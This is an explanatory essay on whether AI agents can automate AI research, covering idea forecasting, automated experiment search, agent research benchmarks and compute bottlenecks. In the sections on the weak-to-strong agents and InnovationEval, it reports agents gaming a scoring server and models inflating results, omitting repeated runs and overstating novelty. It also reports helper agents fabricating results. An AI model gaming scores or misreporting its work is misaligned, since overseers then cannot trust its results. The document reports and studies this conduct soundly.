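A backlog full of weak ideas would do little harm if AI systems could pick out the good ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave language models pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which method had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

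GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right 51.9% of the time, and the other leading models did about as badly. A model had to name the same winner when the two ideas appeared in the opposite order, so some of these failures may have come from inconsistency. The team then trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs and scored 63.6% on unpublished projects from the execution study, some of which began as AI ideas.

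Human experts found the task very hard. On 45 pairs of NLP ideas, the majority view of five experts was right 22 times, about what chance would give, while the system was right 29 times. That difference of seven pairs is small, and the system did worse here than on the full test. The experts shared an intuition about which ideas would work, since each agreed with the majority about 75% of the time, but it didn't help them on these pairs.

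Even a mediocre forecaster can be valuable. Suppose it approves 77% of good ideas and rejects 77% of bad ones, which is a simplification, since choosing between two ideas is a different task. If the laboratory applies it to the original 100 ideas and tests 20 of those it approves, the laboratory finds about 5 good ones instead of 2. If the list also includes the 900 AI ideas, 20 tests find only about 1. The forecaster roughly triples the number of good ideas found in both cases, but this does not make up for the weak ideas that the AI system added.

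Real backlogs may also be harder to sort than these pairs. The methods in the pairs came from published papers, so somebody had already thought them worth testing and writing up. A system sorting a backlog must also recognise ideas that are unsound from the start. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and Kanke describes the result as a strong bias towards approval.

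Some research has no benchmark that could settle which idea was better. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers compared research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. On the 92 pairs with the clearest preferences, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most other models were close to chance. Other human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Models are clearly worse than human researchers at predicting what experts prefer. It is harder to say whether they are worse at recognising good research, because the NLP experts also agreed with each other and were still wrong about half the time.

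Current models are not obviously good at choosing among their own ideas either. In Kanke's test, each model ranked its five experiments before anyone ran them. Its top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but not detectably more often than the experiment the model had written down first. The test covered only seven papers, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

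Anthropic compared its models' choices with those of its researchers at 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

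Winning at these moments is easier than it sounds, because Anthropic selected ones where the researcher had chosen poorly and many alternatives would have been better. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that figure also holds for Mythos Preview, it would choose better than the researchers overall only if the researchers chose poorly more than about two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that the models' judgement improved noticeably in five months, though it was another Claude model that decided which choices were better.

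### Trying ideas instead of judging them

If 10 of a laboratory's 100 ideas are good, it can find them by testing all 100, without predicting which will work. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), argues for this approach on the grounds that AI can search through more ways of training a model than people could explore by hand. It describes an automated idea executor, which takes ideas in plain language and returns a score for each.

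*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests research ideas by running them as experiments. One part uses a language model to turn each idea into changes to an existing program, retrying if the changes do not fit. A second part finds free computers, and a third runs the experiments and records the scores. The model that proposes ideas then receives the results. In each new round, it produces some variations on ideas that beat the starting program and some ideas meant to be completely different. The share of variations starts at half and grows.

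The team tried this on two problems. The first was to make a small model better at mathematics within a fixed time through post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. The search raised accuracy from the starting method's 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The second problem was to speed up pre-training, the initial learning from text. The search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

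Most of the ideas were no good. In the post-training task, the average idea from each model scored between 44% and 48%, typically no better than the unchanged program. The search succeeded because it needed only a few good ideas among 500, and their scores showed which ones were good. It also used earlier results to guide new ideas, and with GPT-5 it soon did clearly better than the same number of ideas generated without feedback.

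Trying every idea takes a lot of compute, however. Each pre-training idea ran on eight chips for 25 minutes, so ten rounds of 80 ideas would take about 2,700 chip-hours for a model with only 124 million parameters. Nobody could run 800 trials at the size of a frontier model, so a laboratory would have to test ideas on small models. Si and colleagues did not check whether their best ideas still worked on large ones. Picking the highest of 500 scores also favours lucky results. Two of the three models in the search stopped finding improvements early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept making progress.

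The team then tried to train the model to propose better ideas, using the results for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The average idea improved, but the best one did not. The model had learned to propose safe ideas more often. In the pre-training task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

### Is taste a lasting human advantage?

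One view is that people will keep an advantage in research taste for a long time. Anthropic writes that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more compute and data. The reinforcement learning result shows how that could happen, since training rewards ideas that reliably work, while research often depends on rare ideas that work extremely well. There are also few examples to learn from, because a researcher may need years to find out whether a research programme was a good choice, and will hardly ever learn what the alternatives would have achieved.

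Anthropic suggests that taste might instead be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. The jump from 52% to 77% after training on past results supports this. So does *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which describes a model that learned from citations to judge which papers would have more impact. The model could also judge papers from later years and from fields outside its training. But citations partly measure popularity, so such a model might neglect unfashionable ideas that a good researcher would notice.

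The best evidence for the second view comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. They set eight problems in AI research and separated taste from coding. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder carried out the experiments for every participant. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. The score that matters most is the compute multiplier:

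compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a result / compute the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed less than half as much compute as the best expert to reach a good solution. With only eight problems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final solutions, measured without regard to compute, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

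This is strong evidence that AI can acquire at least some research taste. However, Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and deliberately chose ones where a model could get quick feedback on its performance, so it could correct a bad guess with the next experiment. Kanke's models had to rank their experiments without seeing any results, and the evidence that they had good judgement was much weaker.

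Both views may therefore be right about different parts of the job. Models already seem to match experts at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem, and AI research has many such problems, so within weeks a laboratory can collect thousands of results to train models on. Choosing which problems to work on yields far fewer results to learn from, and nobody has yet shown that a model does it as well as a good researcher.

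## Can AI systems carry out research by themselves?

After choosing good experiments, a researcher still has to write the code, get it to run, notice when a result makes no sense, and decide what to do when the original plan fails. Premise 3 is that AI systems become able to do all of this. In 2025 the coding looked like the hardest part. By the middle of 2026, agents could write and run experiments for days with very little help, but their projects still often failed.

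### From ideas to working experiments

In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued that language models could already produce novel ideas, and that the fundamental bottleneck was carrying out the experiments to test them. Their evidence came mainly from benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the 75 machine learning competitions in MLE-Bench. On PaperBench, which requires a model to reproduce published papers from scratch, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.4% of the marks for writing the code, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned only 1.8% of the marks for getting the code to run and 0.7% for matching the published results. The comparison is loose because these figures come from different models, but writing plausible pieces of code was evidently much easier than making them work together as an experiment.

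Zhu and colleagues also had an AI reviewer grade 28 papers from five automated research systems, and it found weak experiments in all 28. One of the five systems was The AI Scientist, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The AI Scientist starts with a broad topic, proposes ideas, and searches the literature to drop any that are too similar to existing work. It then tests an idea through a branching search. A language model writes a program for an experiment and runs it. If the program crashes, the system can try to repair it. If the program works, the system can produce several modified versions and continue from the most promising one. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, adjusting its settings, running the main experiments, and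 measuring how much each component contributes. The best program from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Finally, the system writes a paper and an automated reviewer scores it. The whole process takes from a few hours to just over 15 hours.

The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, whose reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored an average of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. It was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review of this kind. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising work at every stage, so the result doesn't show how often the system produces a decent paper. The team thought that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Common faults included naive ideas and incorrect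 implementations.

The score of 6.33 also casts some doubt on Zhu and colleagues' AI reviewer, which gave three of the same system's papers an average of 2.3 out of 10. It may have scored the others too low as well. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark evidence was stronger but quickly went out of date.

By April 2026, a system described in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was winning medals in about 82% of the competitions in MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It averaged about 34% on PaperBench. In the original PaperBench study, leading doctoral researchers had reached 41% in 48 hours. The system had 24 hours and a single chip for each paper, and the better-scoring version cost about $12 a paper. A different model graded its work, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

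Much of the improvement came from better record-keeping. An agent working on a long project can lose track of what it has already tried, because a language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Chen and colleagues had their agents write plans, results and explanations of failures into shared files for later agents to read. Without these shared files, the medal rate fell by about 32 percentage points. Poor record-keeping may therefore explain part of what looked like a lack of coding ability in 2025.

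Other failures had more to do with scientific judgement than with code. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an attempt to take four research ideas from hypothesis to finished paper with a team of six AI agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The weaknesses were most obvious in work that needed scientific judgement, such as planning an experiment or interpreting the results. In one case, the standard method used for comparison performed 95% below established results, which made the comparison meaningless, but the system went on to test its hypothesis anyway.

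### Nine agents working towards a score

The most impressive result for automated research comes from Wen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose agents worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, without always knowing which answers are right. To simulate this, researchers train a strong model only on the answers of a weaker one, which makes many mistakes, and try to get the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

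The standard measure of success is the share of the gap that a method closes:

performance gap recovered = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*)

Here *teacher* is the weak model's score, *student* is the score of the strong model that learned from it, and *ceiling* is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. Suppose the teacher score is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student score of 70% then recovers half of the gap, or 0.5.

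Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel, each in an isolated workspace with a different broad direction to explore. The agents proposed their own ideas, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. They posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use. Whenever an agent had new predictions, it could send them to a server for scoring. The models they trained were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so a training run took less than two hours.

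After five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, the agents' best method had recovered 0.97 of the gap on a test of which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of it. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

However, the human baseline was modest. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The experiment therefore does not show whether the agents would have beaten a human team that spent 800 hours looking for something new. But few laboratories could hire such a team for $18,000, and two people could not do 800 hours of work in five days.

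The broad starting directions helped. When Wen and colleagues left them out, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. But in earlier trials, agents made much less progress when they worked from a large pool of detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and the agents wasted compute on them instead of following up early results. These trials were small, but they count against the hope that a backlog of ideas would speed up automated researchers. Ideas that an agent forms after seeing the latest results may be more useful.

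The methods also worked less reliably outside the setting where the agents found them. The best one still worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. The team then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's full-scale training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not adapt the method well enough, which is plausible, since they tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the larger model. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of particular models and datasets.

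Some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and saw which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up or down. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and only a very strict limit on the number of submissions stopped them. The team found them by examining the agents' work, so the experiment still needed people despite its automatic score.

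### Matching a method from an unseen paper

Epoch AI's InnovationEval set a higher standard. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results, in which the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), where a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

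GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. The evaluation covered coming up with an idea, implementing it, analysing the results and trying again. Epoch AI then measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the existing method each agent had achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 55 would have achieved half of the improvement.

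On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and part of its improvement came from repeatedly running nearly the same training. After Epoch AI adjusted for both, 15% remained, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. Training results vary by chance, so an agent that repeats a useless method many times and reports the best run will appear to have made progress. If results typically vary by about one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned these repeats only briefly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's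 report omitted its own. Both reports also exaggerated how new the methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but either way somebody had to check every result.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing the method, without citing a source for the idea. Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several disappointing results. Even with this likely advantage, no model matched the original paper's results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, which partly supports Zhu and colleagues' earlier diagnosis. By 2026 the models could produce code that ran, but they struggled to make a complicated method perform as well as it should.

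This is one comparison with one paper. Journals and conferences mostly publish attempts that worked, so many competent researchers would fail to match a published method with 3,000 hours of chip time. The result is good evidence against reliable, fully automated innovation in mid-2026, but weaker evidence that the agents were worse than a typical researcher. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

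### Two research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score for an agent to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. One or more of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

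One experiment used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting changes in table and spreadsheet data that could make a model's predictions unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's research question for up to six days, with $3,000 of API credit, additional money for chips, and full internet access.

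The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The team had to fix only a fault in the software that ran the agents. Before the results were known, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors. Only a year after Zhu and colleagues wrote, experts were underestimating how well AI systems could implement research.

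Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the data paper got 1. The reviewers liked the agents' opening hypotheses, which resembled their own early approaches, but thought the experiments were badly chosen and the conclusions did not follow from them.

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to spend around 40 hours exploring three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificially altered data. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design would have no advantage. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, pointed out that a few failed attempts could not establish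 this.

Criticism did not lead the agents to correct their most serious mistakes. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and over fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all much the same. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

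Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly. The agents also forgot instructions as the days went by. Both papers were over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

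However, the team read through the agents' records and found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught the problem each time, and none of these results reached the final papers. Both main agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In InnovationEval, by contrast, both models inflated their results, possibly because they were given a number to increase. The models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

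### How far the rejections generalise

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. This probably did not decide the outcome, given how serious the faults were, but it could have lowered the scores. The project's leaders are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon run out of control, and say so in the paper. They recruited collaborators with other views and published most of the agents' records so that readers could check their interpretation.

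The agents also had less time and far less computing power than the human researchers, who had spent months on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped much, since the agents did not use all they had. The agents' limited exploration supports this, though a larger budget could still have made convincing tests easier to run.

Another possibility is that the software around the model was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent clearly improved on the earlier work by using real examples of changing data. But it also managed its budget badly, in the opposite way. It spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. Its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

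Both models now have stronger successors. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI used the same restricted version, InnovationEval may have underestimated Fable 5's abilities. More recently, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. This suggests that some of the weaknesses have persisted, but Hong's tasks differed from a week of open-ended research, and only repeating the shadow evaluations would show how much the new models have improved.

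### Why a clear score helps

Wen and colleagues' agents could make progress even if most of their attempts failed, because they got a score within hours and built on whatever worked. Without a score, an agent has to judge for itself whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a bad test. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly misjudged this, and a mistake on the first day could spoil the rest of the project.

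A score is not enough, however, since InnovationEval also had one. The results may have differed because one problem left more room for improvement. Most existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision recovered only about a fifth of the gap, so there were probably many ways to do better, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to improve on an already strong method. AI companies have both kinds of problem, and agents will probably progress fastest on those that people have neglected.

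How much these results matter for premise 3 depends on how much AI progress comes from work with a clear score, which nobody has measured. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to bring rapid gains on narrow goals such as making AI systems faster and cheaper to run, but they do not think these gains will lead to explosive progress. Clark describes AI research as mostly enlarging systems and fixing what breaks, which would leave much more for agents to do. Even narrow gains could help with open-ended questions, because a laboratory that trains models more cheaply can run more experiments of every kind.

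Laboratories also have no reason to leave agents alone for six days. A researcher who checked the data project after 14 hours could have noticed that the agent had rejected six approaches on weak evidence, and told it to test the best of them again on real data. A few minutes of advice might have kept more than 100 hours of work from being wasted. Partly automated research therefore looks more promising than the rejections suggest. But a laboratory running 100 such projects would need people to check all of them who know the subject well enough to tell a bad idea from a bad test. It would need more good judgement than before, even with agents doing most of the coding.

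## What holds back research inside AI companies?

An AI company that automates coding speeds up its research only until it runs short of something else. In the imaginary laboratory with 100 ideas a month, staff time ran out first and compute ran out next. A real company could also lack research taste or training data. People who work in AI disagree about which of these four limits research most, which affects how much automation can achieve. Coding agents directly relieve a shortage of engineers, but if compute is scarce, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it.

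### Fast engineers or the right trick

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a forum exchange with a sceptic that most of the labour in AI research is engineering. Taste matters somewhat, but plenty of researchers have it, and AI companies seem to want fast, capable engineers about as much as they want research scientists. Besides setting up experiments, engineers reduce the compute they need and build tools that make later ones easier to run. Greenblatt thought that AI systems doing this work could add as much labour as making every researcher at OpenAI ten times faster.

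The sceptic thought that a shortage of compute, rather than of engineers, holds up experiments, and cited a claim attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. On this view, progress depends on picking the right trick and applying it to a big enough model, and a wrong choice can ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. A good trick also has to work with the others. If it needs a model's internal data in one format, for example, and an existing trick saves time by keeping the data in another, engineers have to drop one or find a clever way to combine them. The sceptic expected AI below human level to at most double the speed of research.

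Greenblatt and the sceptic were partly answering different questions, since Greenblatt was estimating the gain in labour and left open how much progress would follow. The sceptic also argued that AI companies have plenty of money, so if they lacked engineers they would hire more. But no company can hire engineers who work ten times as fast, around the clock, for very little pay. That speed matters when each experiment depends on the one before. Twenty ordinary engineers can't finish a chain of twenty experiments much sooner than one can, but a single very fast engineer can if the experiments themselves are short.

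Engineering help has since become much easier to get. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that experiments that used to take a week of coding now take AI a weekend, though he would not let it design a complex system. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the company's newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), attendance fell this year and one team stopped holding them.

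The shortage has not ended everywhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents succeeded unaided in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

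One constraint could be research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that many people have a long list of ideas they want to try, and that the hard part is choosing among them with very imperfect information. OpenAI's researchers still see this mostly as a human job. According to Infobae, they credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea to a person. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

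### What researchers said in interviews

In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might take them over. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) addresses bottlenecks more directly, using interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined that their employer had replaced each person with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labour. In this scenario, the company's compute kept growing at its usual rate, and it had enough extra compute to run the copies.

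The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. Most thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said that a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. They disagreed about how much better the experiments could get. One thought many people already choose experiments well and that random variation in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought there would be a significant gain if people never ran experiments on questions they later realised were misguided.

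These interviews are now mostly of historical interest. They covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, and in March 2024 none of them could have worked with agents that run experiments for days.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought sorting ideas was harder than producing them.

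The counts show which constraints people mentioned, but not how they would have ranked them. One researcher from a leading company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could reliably evaluate their own answers. Compute could still be the next limit after that. The interviewees were also asked about the period before research is automated, whereas the five people in Forethought's earlier interviews had to imagine that it already was, which would help explain why compute dominated those interviews more.

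### How companies ration compute

How a company distributes compute is better evidence of scarcity than its researchers' general impressions. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said that such research still received most of the company's compute. Even so, faster coding does not help much when a researcher has too few credits to test an idea.

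A security measure at OpenAI in August 2026 provided something like a natural experiment on whether a shortage of compute holds back research. The company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure computing environments. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which took up about 85% of the capacity that Astra had lost. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses ready for most of those chips. This suggests that some research had been waiting for compute, though it may have been worth much less than the work it replaced.

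The agents also compete for chips that could otherwise run experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Companies also need the same chips to serve customers. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would do better to keep the chips for its own research. *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, is more sceptical. It argues that companies are so short of compute that they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to automated researchers, and that they use most of it on fairly predictable improvements to the next model.

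OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer among 101 respondents was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The typical respondent seems to think that coding agents could make up for the loss of 30% of their team's compute. That would be impossible if compute were the only constraint, because progress would then fall by 30% with or without agents. The people doing the work therefore seem to believe that the kind of labour agents supply is still scarce. But they would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their compute, which suggests that compute is somewhat scarcer. The question was hypothetical, and a team with agents can manage with fewer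 people, so the two percentages are only a rough guide to what each input is worth.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods as opposed to more computing power, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A METR employee whom Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* similarly thought that much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

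The remarks are consistent because training a model and finding out how to train it both take compute. A company might need only a modest number of chips for the final training run, but thousands of experiments to find the method that made so few chips enough. So the importance of better methods does not show that clever researchers could do without chips.

### How far labour can replace compute

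The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The company can easily switch between the two if σ is high, but needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which the elasticity stays the same however much of each input a company has:

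research output = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is research compute, *L* is labour, and γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

Take Forethought's scenario, with 900 times the labour, but hold compute fixed at 1 and give the inputs equal weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is

1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/900) ≈ 2.0

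times what it was. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 900, or 30 times what it was. Other values give very different answers for the same increase in labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2.58 | About 300 |

If the elasticity is below 1, there is a ceiling on how far extra labour can raise output. At 0.5, even unlimited labour could no more than double output in this example. The ceiling also depends on the weights, which nobody knows precisely. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceiling at the same elasticity would be four times the original output. The guesses of 2 to 20 by Forethought's interviewees correspond to elasticities between about 0.5 and a little over 0.9. The comparison is loose because they were guessing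 the pace of AI progress as a whole, and the company in their scenario kept buying chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and computing power for 27 combinations of company and year, then looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other. But larger models may need larger experiments, so they repeated the estimate counting experiments near the size of the company's biggest models, and got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean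 that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages double, and companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. This suggests that they can easily switch to whatever has become cheaper. But if the biggest models now need 100 times as much compute, one experiment at that size costs ten times what it used to, or five times as much relative to wages. In that case, companies are spending a growing share of their budgets on something that has become relatively more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

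Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but allowing for the size of the models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the estimate were correct. For the second, they had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. With that ratio fixed, the estimate depends almost entirely on changes in staff numbers, which include people who do no research. The ratio is also doubtful. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research which found that companies use most of their R&D compute for producing data and for internal research, not for final training runs.

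In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a figure of 0.61 for how easily one research task can stand in for another, for example when AI can write code but only people can plan. This figure falls between the two earlier ones but measures something different. Compute in this model means the chips that run automated researchers, and Tadepalli explicitly excludes the chips that run experiments. Tadepalli also points out that the usual formula treats labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that is false, 900 times as much mediocre labour might achieve less than the table suggests, whatever the elasticity.

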